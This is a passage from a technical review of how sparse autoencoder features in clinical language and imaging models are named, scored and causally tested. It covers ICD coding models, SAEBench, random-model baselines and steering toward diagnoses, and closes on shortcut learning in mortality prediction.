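On average, sampling the full range worked better. O'Neill and colleagues did this for their medical SAEs, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to name the features. They also gave it the output words that each feature's direction makes more likely.

Some features never get a name because they fire too rarely. In a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens. A feature for a rare disease could easily be among them if the text is general.

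### Scoring a name

In the original test, *simulation*, a language model predicts from the name how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually run it on a few texts, mostly those where the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less compute, in which the model predicts only whether the feature fires.

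In *detection*, the scoring model receives a feature's name and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Given the name "acute kidney failure", it should select a passage about a patient whose kidneys have stopped working and reject one about a broken hip.

*Fuzzing* does the same for individual tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. If the feature fires on "failure" in "acute kidney failure", marking "failure" in the passage is correct and marking "the" is not.

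Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. One Gemma feature, named "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The name fitted the marked words well, but such verbs appear nearly everywhere, so the name was useless for picking out passages that activate the feature.

*Embedding* scores replace the large scoring model with a small one that turns the name and each passage into vectors. The feature is predicted to activate on the passages whose vectors are closest to the name's. The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

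To check the tests, the researchers had people rate how well 81 names fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Embedding scores reached only 0.32, so they are better for a quick first pass than for judging a single feature. The typical name in the Gemma dictionary was mediocre, with a median score of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for names assigned at random.

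All these scores concern when a feature fires. They test whether it fires when the concept is present and only then, and they leave open whether the model uses it as that concept. For the latter, Paulo and colleagues proposed *intervention scoring*. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the name becomes for a language model that reads the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{name} \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{name} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

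A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe, so the researchers compare features only at equal intervention strength. One feature had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model write words about reputation. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring, so a poor detection or fuzzing score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. Like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, though, intervention scoring shows only what a feature can do when someone strengthens it.

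### What a balanced test hides

Detection and fuzzing usually use equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, but activating examples are much rarer in real text. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

Suppose that a name has 95% recall, meaning that it correctly flags 95% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the feature fires on a share $p$ of all tokens, the share of flagged tokens that are true activations is

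$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall. The same name then gives very different results on a balanced test and on text in which the feature fires on one token in 1,000:

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in total | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens on which the feature fires | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 950 | 950 |
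| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flagged tokens to be correct. The problem is milder for whole passages. If the activations are spread evenly, about 3% of 32-token passages contain one, and precision at the same error rates is about 38%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common the activations are.

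A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a rare feature's name is accurate. O'Neill and colleagues tested each medical feature on 50 activating passages and a similar number of non-activating ones. If a name produces no errors on 50 non-activating passages, its true error rate on such passages could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The name for the infectious mononucleosis feature had an F1 of 1.00, but because the feature is rare, most of the passages flagged using that name in hospital notes could still be false positives.

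These scores are still useful for comparing two names for the same feature, or two SAEs on the same test. But an auditor who wants to use a feature to identify acute kidney failure in a patient's record needs to know its precision when the condition is as common as it is in real notes, and measuring that requires a large unfiltered sample of notes.

### Near misses and better names

The non-activating examples in the standard test are also too easy. If they concern football and tax returns, a scoring model will do equally well with the names "medicine", "kidney disease" and "acute kidney failure". The medical study's non-activating examples were harder because they were all exam questions, but a random exam question seldom comes close to describing acute kidney failure. Better examples for this feature would be "no evidence of acute kidney failure", "chronic kidney disease" and "acute heart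 failure".

Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses automatically by using texts that activate features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which many names did not distinguish between such features. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a name as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, moderate if the name predicts unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger if the name still holds when tested on near misses and counterexamples. They also describe a test for *descriptive collision*, in which one description also fits unrelated features.

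Newer methods build such tests into the naming. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes several competing names for a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, runs the prompts and revises the names. On Gemma 2 models, the resulting names were better than those from a single request. For a kidney feature, the agent could try the same diagnosis with and without a negation.

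*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses vague wording by replacing free-text names with a small structured language for describing features. The structured names were about as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. In a user study, they helped people predict what features do. Consistent wording would make it easier to spot features in a medical dictionary that have the same name.

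### Tests that need no written name

A low detection score can mean a bad feature or a bad name. *Intruder detection* tests the feature without its name. An evaluator sees several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't fit. With five texts, guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared people and language models on this task. Their results had a correlation of 0.84, so a language model is a reasonable stand-in for a person on general text. Human results correlated less with fuzzing (0.69) and detection (0.50). The intruder was easiest to spot among texts from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, and harder to spot as activations weakened. The paper also proposes a faster version in which a small embedding model compares the texts, but its results correlated less with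 human results (0.48).

Intruder detection tests only whether the activating texts share a theme, which is the weakest of the three senses of "monosemantic". The result also depends on the intruder. Among four kidney patients, a patient with a hip fracture is much easier to spot than one with chronic kidney disease. A later section describes how clinicians did on this test with features from a medical coding model.

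Medicine also has labels that researchers can compare with activations directly. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, did this for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They calculated the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between each feature $i$ and each of the 14 labels $j$ in the CheXpert dataset, then measured how evenly a feature's correlations were spread:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{|\rho_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{i,k}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{i,j} \log_2 p_{i,j}$$

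A low $H_i$ means that the feature is mostly associated with one label. The average was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 for the model's raw numbers, a small improvement equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 labels instead of 5.2. The team had picked the SAE that did best on this measure with the same images. The measure doesn't depend on how strong the correlations are. A feature with a correlation of 0.02 with pneumonia and zero with everything else gets a perfect score of 0 bits, while one that correlates with both fluid in the lungs (0.6) and an enlarged heart (0.5) gets about 1 bit.

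The correlations themselves are more informative than their spread. A high correlation is evidence that a feature fires when the diagnosis is present and not otherwise, but the feature may be tracking something that often accompanies the diagnosis, such as a chest tube. The MIMIC labels are coarser still, since each code covers a whole hospital stay.

A medical *ontology*, a structured list of terms and the relations between them, allows a finer comparison. In the ICD hierarchy, the code for unspecified acute kidney failure sits under acute kidney failure, with chronic kidney disease as a neighbour. If a feature fires on notes with either the acute or the chronic code, the hierarchy gives a broader name that covers both. Neighbouring codes also provide near misses for testing a name. But an ontology has no entry for formal phrasing or a discharge template, so a method that must choose a code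 will give such features a clinical name anyway. (A later section describes a team that restricted its names to ICD codes.) Comparing only a name's wording with the ontology shows that it is a proper medical term, but not whether it describes when the feature fires.

### The same scores from a model that has learned nothing

If a good score shows that an SAE has found what a model learned, an SAE for a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

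- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training, before any learning
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, except that the vectors for the tokens at input and output stayed as trained
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it occurred

The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 features active per token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B name them, and scored the names mainly with fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions were also closer to each other on reconstruction measures than either was to the control. Results were similar when the researchers used ten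 times as much training text for two of the models and when they varied the dictionary width for a third.

The control shows where the good scores come from. In a randomised model, the token "creatinine" still starts from the same vector each time, and random layers don't erase that. Suppose the starting activation is $x = Dz$, with a few active strengths in $z$ and the directions in $D$. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

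$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few strengths are active, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Heap and colleagues found features for single words such as "papers" and "tasks" in the randomised models. Such features are easy to name, and the names predict activations well.

This casts doubt on many of the best-scoring medical examples. A feature that fires on the word "mononucleosis" would get a high score whether the model had learned about the disease or only passed the word through its layers. Fuzzing and detection can test whether a feature's name fits, but not whether the feature depends on the language model's training. They do distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, an SAE whose own weights were random scored only 0.55 on fuzzing.

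There are some objections to the result. The scores separated trained and random versions better in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest this is because a knight fork, unlike a rare word, isn't already a sparse pattern in the input. One could also argue that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving its input, and that the SAE describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but claim that average scores don't show it. Their evidence comes from one family of models, one text collection and a naming model that is now old.

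They call for two additions to the usual scores. One is a randomised model as a routine baseline. The other is a measure of how abstract the features are. As a start, they calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "dialysis" has an $H$ of 0. One that fires equally on "dialysis", "creatinine", "renal" and "kidney" has an $H$ of 2. In the trained models, $H$ rose with depth, but in the randomised ones it stayed low. A high value alone is no achievement, since the control's features had high values and meaningless names. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had names that fitted. An auditor could ask for this combination before accepting a feature as a diagnosis.

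External labels, such as the organs shown in an image, may separate trained from random models better than automated names do. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three image models, using CT and MRI scans. They scored features by whether the ten images that activated them most showed the same few organs. Across 32 SAE settings, scores ran from 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3, a general-purpose model, and from 0.04 to 0.39 for the biomedical model BiomedParse. An untrained copy of BiomedParse scored 0.04 to 0.20. BiomedParse's best scores therefore depend on training, but its lowest are no better than the untrained copy's. Wesp and colleagues left the untrained model out of their naming test because it lacked semantic structure, so they can't say whether its features would have received convincing names.

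A randomised model is too weak a baseline for claims about medical fine-tuning, because a feature can outscore it even if the model learned about kidneys during general pretraining. A better baseline is an SAE trained the same way on the model before fine-tuning. If that SAE's kidney features score as well, the names are not evidence of what fine-tuning added.

### SAEBench and its spelling test

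*SAEBench* (2025) collects several tests into one benchmark so that researchers can compare SAEs on more than reconstruction. It has become a common reference point for new SAE designs. Its tests bear on different claims:

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Core measures | Insert reconstructions into the model | The SAE preserves activations; nothing about meaning |
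| Automated interpretation | Score names with detection | Features fire where their names predict |
| Sparse probing | Predict a label, such as a profession, from one or a few features | A few features track the concept |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove features for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | The cue and the target have separate features |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the features for one class | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |
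| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity | The attribute changes and related ones do not |
| Unlearning | Suppress features for one subject | The model loses that subject and keeps others |
| Feature absorption | Look for words where a first-letter feature stays silent | The feature fires whenever it should |

SCR and TPP intervene on features but measure the effect on small classifiers that researchers train separately. They therefore provide weaker evidence about what the model itself uses than RAVEL or unlearning, which measure the effect on the model's own output.

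The tests often disagree, so an overall ranking of SAEs would depend on which tests are included. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned existing SAEs so that their reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions less. For SAEs with a plain ReLU, scores on sparse probing and RAVEL improved, but scores on SCR got worse. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, and scores on SCR and TPP improved while those on RAVEL and unlearning got worse.

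Some of the tests may not measure quality at all. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SCR and TPP led to opposite conclusions about whether one SAE differed from another only because it had fewer live features. The paper also reports that, on artificial data with known features, TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with how well an SAE had recovered those features, and SCR ranked a perfect solution below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench's general quality metrics but excludes absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure. The audit also lists a newer version of sparse probing that SAEBench added after publication.

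The absorption test looks for cases where a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. A later section discusses this problem for clinical concepts. The test uses spelling because a program can check the answer. For example, a feature for "starts with S" should fire on every word that starts with S.

O'Neill and colleagues reasonably object that the spelling test is no use for judging features in a specialised field. "Acute kidney failure" and "renal failure" can describe the same patient but start with different letters. A word's first letter depends only on the word, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a negation, a blood test two lines earlier or the rest of the note. Patients also often have several diseases, most of them rare, while a word has only one first letter. An SAE could pass the spelling test and still have a kidney disease feature that doesn't activate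 for one kind of kidney disease. A medical version of the test would have to check for this directly, using notes in which someone had marked where each condition appears.

The other tests adapt to medicine more easily. Sparse probing needs only labelled texts, so researchers could replace the profession labels with diagnoses. For SCR, the misleading cue could be a hospital's note template.

### How often clinicians have checked the names

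None of the three medical studies in this section describes a clinician checking the feature names. O'Neill and colleagues mention human evaluations in their abstract, but the paper details only its automated scoring and doesn't say who the evaluators were. Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma name the features and then judge the names on balanced sets of X-rays. Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma for both jobs and describe expert evaluation as a key next step. Paulo and colleagues used human raters, but to judge names for general web text, which takes no medical training.

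Using the same model to name features and test the names is a particular worry. Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma for both steps, but in separate calls with different prompts, which they argue keeps the judge from simply recognising its own output. When choosing from five names, the judge ranked the right one first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. But if MedGemma confuses two findings when naming a feature, it will probably confuse them again when judging the name, whereas a radiologist might not.

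Renzulli and colleagues found 21 names for SAE features with an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for the model's raw numbers, and took this as a sign that the SAE's features were easier to interpret. But the SAE had 8,192 features and the raw vector only 512 numbers. If the team tested all of them, the success rates were similar, at 0.26% for the features and 0.39% for the raw numbers. A clinician might also object that many of the 21 names combine several findings, such as "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", and eight include pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The most accurate name, at 82%, combines severe oedema, trapped air and air under the skin. A doctor could say whether that is one recognisable condition or a list of things that sick patients in this dataset tend to have.

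A clinician could check a dictionary's feature names by rating a random sample of 100, which would estimate the share of correct names to within about ten percentage points. For each feature, the clinician would need to see weak activations and near misses as well as the strongest examples, because with only the strongest examples they could confirm only that those examples share a theme.

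## Removing and amplifying features in a medical coding model

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see how the model's output changes, because a feature can fire without affecting the output. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) did this for a model that assigns ICD codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each of the model's outputs is the probability of a diagnosis or procedure, so the effect of removing a feature is easy to read.

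### From a discharge summary to a list of codes

The model is PLM-ICD, which Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, built by fine-tuning a language model that had already learned from biomedical text. The version that Wu and colleagues studied uses a medical RoBERTa with 110 million parameters. A discharge summary in MIMIC-III averages about 2,000 tokens, and such models usually accept only 512 at once, so PLM-ICD processes the summary in segments and joins the results. This gives one activation $x_t$ of 768 numbers for each token $t$. Every code $c$ then has its own attention weights $a_{c,t}$, which add up to 1 over the tokens:

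$$D_c = \sum_t a_{c,t}\, x_t, \qquad p_c = \sigma(L_c \cdot D_c)$$

$L_c$ is a learned vector for the code, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each code gets a separate probability, so a patient can have many codes. Wu and colleagues call these "softmax" probabilities, but softmax probabilities would have to add up to 1.

PLM-ICD is no longer a leading medical coding model. *ShifaMind* (Sved and Lu, 2026) compared several models on 50 common codes in MIMIC-IV, and PLM-ICD's F1 averaged 0.650 across the codes. LAAT, an older recurrent network that also uses a separate set of attention weights for each code, averaged 0.711.

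Wu and colleagues trained two SAEs on the last-layer activations, using 38,427 notes. This is the third set-up, in which the SAE is trained on the medically tuned model itself. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the number of activation dimensions. One used the ordinary L1 penalty, and the other used SPINE, an older method whose penalty includes the term $f_i(1 - f_i)$. This term is zero when a feature's strength is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes features to be either off or fully on.

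Both SAEs kept nearly all the information needed for coding. The model's F1 was 0.262 with its own activations, 0.258 with the L1 reconstructions and 0.260 with SPINE's.

### Subtracting a feature

To ablate feature $i$, the researchers subtracted its strength times its direction from the token's activation, then recalculated every code's probability:

$$\tilde x = x - f_i\, d_i, \qquad \delta_c = p_c(x) - p_c(\tilde x)$$

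Suppose that all the attention falls on one token, which has a wound-breakdown feature at strength 1 and a depression feature at strength 0.5, with perpendicular directions. With invented weights, the score for a wound infection is 5 times the wound strength minus 2, the score for a reopened wound is 3 times the wound strength minus 3, and the score for depression is 4 times the depression strength minus 3. Removing the wound feature has the following effect:

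| Code | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postoperative wound infection | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Reopened surgical wound | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Depressive disorder | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues summarised such results by dividing the drop in the most probable code by the total change in all the others. Here the ratio is 0.83/0.45, or about 1.8. A higher ratio is supposed to mean a more precise explanation, but the change in the reopened-wound code lowers the ratio, even though a doctor would expect a wound feature to affect both wound codes.

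In the main experiment, they ablated features only in the tokens that the model's attention highlighted for the most probable code. According to the appendix, these were the top 5% of tokens by attention weight, and they removed only the most relevant feature from each. For comparison, they removed principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), single activation values, random directions and whole tokens. They also repeated the ablations on all tokens.

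| Part removed | Drop in top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio | Ratio without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE feature | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 | 0.005 |
| SPINE feature | 0.862 | 2.70 | 0.319 | 0.061 |
| Principal component | 0.834 | 2.63 | 0.318 | 0.019 |
| Whole token | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 | |
| Raw number | 0.575 | 2.11 | 0.273 | 0.001 |
| Random direction | 0.845 | 387.90 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

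The L1 SAE has the best ratio, but for the same drop in the top code, removing an SAE feature disturbed the other codes only about 3% less than deleting the entire token. The table has no error bars, so it isn't clear that this difference is real. An earlier pair of SAEs had ratios of 0.141 and 0.147, compared with 0.138 for both principal components and whole tokens, and in that pair SPINE was ahead of L1.

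Most of the precision comes from attention. Without attention, the disturbance from L1 features rose from 2.6 to 184, and their ratio fell below that of principal components. SPINE was less affected, with a ratio about three times that of principal components.

The first four rows may be similar because one direction makes up most of a highlighted token's activation. Removing the top feature, the top principal component or the whole token would then have much the same effect. The random directions are a poor control here, since the researchers describe ablating them as essentially adding noise and don't say that they matched its size to that of the features.

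An experiment in the appendix favours the SAEs more clearly. With the earlier pair, the researchers deleted half of the highlighted tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct code by only 0.05, evidently because the remaining tokens carried enough evidence. When they also removed the top SAE feature from the remaining tokens, the probability fell by 0.51, compared with 0.21 for the top principal component. However, they considered these SAEs badly trained because the training data had included padding (filler tokens that bring texts to equal length).

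Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, called *sufficiency*, which replaces each highlighted token's activation with a single feature's contribution, $f_i d_i$. If that feature is sufficient for the prediction, the top code's probability should stay about the same. It fell by 0.14 with L1 features and by 0.46 with SPINE features, but rose by 0.03 with random directions. They call these results mixed and do not explain them. The results make it hard to treat a single SAE feature as a complete explanation for why the model predicted a code.

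### Why the model attended to "and"

The study began with a case where the model's attention highlighted the word "and" for code 998.59, a postoperative wound infection. By the last layer, the activation for "and" also contains information from the surrounding words, and the SAE found a feature in it that the researchers named "failure of wound healing". Without knowing this, a doctor would take the highlight for an error.

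To test whether this happens generally, they ablated features across a sample of notes and listed the ten codes each feature affected most. Then they collected 12,891 stop words (common ones such as "and" and "of") that attention had marked as highly relevant to a code. They counted a stop word as explained if that code appeared in the lists for the word's most active features. The L1 SAE explained 91% of the stop words and SPINE 89%, compared with 61% for raw numbers, 53% for principal components and 37% for random directions.

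This supports the idea that the stop words carry clinical information that the model uses for the code in question. The size of the SAEs' advantage is less certain. Random directions scored 37%, even though ten codes drawn at random from several thousand would almost never include the right one, so the test is lenient. A token can have several highly active features, and each can add as many as ten codes to the list. The researchers counted a feature as highly active if it was in the top 3.5% for that token, which allows up to 215 of an SAE's 6,144 features but only 27 of the 768 raw numbers. The SAE's list would be much shorter if few of its features were active, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many were.

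The wound feature also fits its name less well than it seems to. In the version printed in the appendix, which comes from an earlier SAE, it fires about equally on "dehiscence" (the reopening of a wound), "and", "first", "wound", "sex", "service" and "summary". Several of these words come from the headings of a discharge summary, so the feature may respond to a whole note about a failed wound rather than to a particular passage. Most of the codes it affects concern operations on the chest wall or infection inside the chest, which suggests a narrower concept, such as a chest wound that breaks down after surgery. Code 998.59 isn't among the eleven codes listed.

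### Turning features up on a blank note

Ablation can only test features that are already active. To test the others, Wu and colleagues gave the model a blank note made of padding tokens, clamped one feature at a time to a strength of 50, and looked for codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. They called each such rise a decision flip.

In the invented example, both features have a strength of 0 on a blank note, and all three codes have probabilities of 0.12 or less. Clamping the wound feature to 50 raises both wound codes to almost 1 and leaves the depression code at 0.05. Adding a meaningless direction such as (0.6, 0.8) at the same strength raises the wound feature by 30 and the depression feature by 40, so all three codes flip. A flip is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a clinical concept unless the codes that flip match that concept.

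To check this, the researchers repeated the stop-word test, using the codes that each feature raised when clamped instead of the codes that fell when they removed it:

| | Codes flipped | Directions that flipped a code | Stop words explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 3,449 | 928 | 55% |
| SPINE | 3,681 | 1,353 | 89% |
| Principal components | 511 | 10 | 32% |
| Raw numbers | 1 | 1 | 26% |
| Random directions | 3,681 | 768 | 26% |

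The cleaned version of MIMIC-III has 3,681 codes, according to *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024), so SPINE features and random directions both flipped every code in the dataset. The two differ in the last column, where SPINE's 89% is good evidence that its features push the model towards related codes, although the problem of longer lists applies here too. The L1 SAE did much worse here than in the ablation test.

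Only 15% of the L1 features and 22% of the SPINE features flipped any code. Because there were fewer of these features than codes, Wu and colleagues suggest that the features represent broader concepts than the codes do.

The conditions were also far from normal use, where the model never has to code a blank note. The clamped value was also extreme, about a hundred times the strongest activations reported for the earlier SAEs, which are below 0.5. The result therefore calls for the same caution as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

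### Could doctors recognise the concepts?

A licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, both collaborators of the researchers, took the intruder test described in the previous section. Each feature had five texts, so guessing would score 20%. A medical language model took the same test on all the features.

| | Medical experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 49% | 46% |
| SPINE | 56% | 44% |
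| Raw numbers | 45% | 39% |
| Principal components | 41% | 29% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |

With 100 samples per method, each of the experts' scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7. The L1 SAE's 5-point lead over random directions could easily be due to chance. SPINE's 12-point lead is more suggestive but still inconclusive. The language model judged thousands of SAE features, so the gap of 5 to 7 points in its scores is probably real, though small.

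The 44% for random directions is more surprising, because it is more than twice the rate of guessing. The model's last layer seems to place tokens from similar clinical passages close together, so the strongest examples along almost any direction have something in common. An SAE feature therefore has to score higher than random directions, and comparing it only with guessing would make it look much more readable than it is.

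Some features convincingly represent a single clinical concept. For example, feature 1243 in the SPINE dictionary fires on "atrial fibrillation", "afib" and "a fib", so it isn't just matching one string. Feature 264 fires on words about food, emptying of the stomach and collapsed lungs, and clamping it raises the model's score for the acidosis code (acidosis is an excess of acid in the body). Wu and colleagues argue that these topics share a theme, but a reader could just as well call the feature polysemantic. They could not identify a theme for feature 129.

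The evidence that the coding model uses these directions is therefore better than the evidence that doctors can interpret them. Removing features changes the predicted codes, and clamping SPINE features makes codes more likely that mostly fit those features. But principal components were nearly as precise in the main ablation, and about half of the SAE features failed the experts' test. The study doesn't establish that an individual feature is both interpretable and what leads the model to predict a code.

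### Putting the dictionary inside the model

In a second study, *DILA*, the same researchers (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) made the SAE part of the coding model. They replaced PLM-ICD's attention weight calculation with a table that links each feature to each code. The features active in a token, multiplied by a code's column in the table, determine the token's attention weight for that code. They then trained the SAE and the coder together.

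Coding performance did not suffer, with an average F1 per code of 27.2%, against 26.5% for a PLM-ICD model retrained with the same settings. The features were also easier to recognise than the dense attention values in PLM-ICD. The two experts found the intruder 67% and 69% of the time with the features, compared with 43% and 42% with the dense values, a gap too large to be noise. The study's "random" baseline used randomly chosen texts, on which the experts scored about 20%, so it doesn't show how much better the features are than random directions. The experts also agreed with 83% and 92% of the names that a medical language model gave to features it could identify, which is one of the few direct checks of feature names by clinicians.

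When Wu and colleagues deleted the table entries linking a note's active features to its top code, that code's probability fell by 0.954 and no other code changed. Deleting the highlighted tokens caused the same drop but also a total change of 21.7 in the other codes. The table's design guarantees that editing one code's entries can't affect the others, because each code has its own column. The table also controls only which tokens the model attends to. The final decision still uses those tokens' ordinary dense activations, so the features explain only part of each prediction.

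The table makes some errors easy to spot, such as a link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. The model often wrongly assigned the code for an injection of platelet inhibitors, so the researchers tried removing that code's links to irrelevant features, such as one for trisomy disorders. False positives fell from 164 to 158, but false negatives rose from 66 to 68. Finding a wrong association did not make the model easy to fix. Mu and Chen instead suppress unwanted features during fine-tuning, as the next section describes.

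Sved and Lu give their coding model 160 concepts named in advance, such as fever and low blood pressure, instead of using SAEs. Its average F1 of 0.712 on the 50 common codes is about the same as LAAT's. But the concept scores that a clinician would inspect come from a separate output that plays no part in the diagnosis, so a clearly named concept may not be the reason for a prediction.

### Steering larger models towards a diagnosis

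A more recent causal test uses larger models and better controls, though none of the models is a dedicated coder. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, asked 11 open Qwen and Gemma models to classify MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into 17 broad ICD chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each chapter $C$, they took the average SAE code of the notes in the chapter, subtracted the average code of all other notes, and decoded the difference:

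$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\big(\bar f_{C} - \bar f_{\text{not } C}\big)$$

The result combines many features into one direction. They added this direction, at various strengths and layers, to the activation of the last token before the answer. To avoid flattering themselves, they chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half, which came from different patients. They also subtracted the effect of random directions of the same size. The table gives a selection of the results:

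| Model | Probability of correct chapter | Change after steering | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| II-Medical-8B (medical) | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it (medical) | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it (medical) | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

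Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models causally use these concepts. The Qwen results support this, with modest but clear effects. The Gemma results are much weaker. For two of the Gemma models, the confidence interval includes zero, and for MedGemma 4B, random directions did slightly better. The researchers warn that the MedGemma result may reflect the SAE, which came from the general model it is based on.

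To check this problem for II-Medical-8B, they trained a new SAE on the medical model itself. Its chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from the original SAE. Reusing the original SAE therefore seems to work reasonably well for broad categories like these, but this result is only weak evidence about features for single diseases.

They also steered three models while the models wrote their own diagnoses. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, and steering towards a wrong chapter worsened the results. In practice, nobody knows the correct chapter in advance, so the researchers suggest using the hospital department as a guide, although it would sometimes indicate the wrong chapter.

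Their results also show that a readable concept may have little influence on the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapters were almost equally easy to tell apart at every depth, but steering changed the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.283 in the most responsive layers and by only 0.022 in others. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in clinical triage, where mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

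## Suppressing documentation artifacts while fine-tuning a clinical model

A model that predicts whether a patient will die soon after leaving hospital should base its answer on the patient's condition. But discharge notes also contain section headings, checkboxes, separators and template sentences, which can correlate with the outcome for reasons specific to one hospital. If the ward with the sickest patients has its own template, a model can predict deaths fairly well by recognising that template. This is called *shortcut learning*. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) points out that templates differ between hospitals and specialties and change over time, so a model that relies on them may fail elsewhere.

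In the DILA experiment, removing a wrong association from a finished model barely improved its coding. Mu and Chen's August 2026 paper describes Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), which instead removes artifacts during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn from other evidence.

### Predicting deaths after discharge

The task, taken from a public benchmark, is to predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge note whether the patient died outside the hospital within 30 days. The benchmark has 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients in MIMIC-IV, and in about 1,830 cases (3.7%) the patient died. *CLSGen* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the records of deaths outside the hospital come from Massachusetts death certificates and that the benchmark excludes patients discharged to hospice care. This exclusion removes many of the easiest cases. The test set of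 7,568 notes includes only about 270 deaths.

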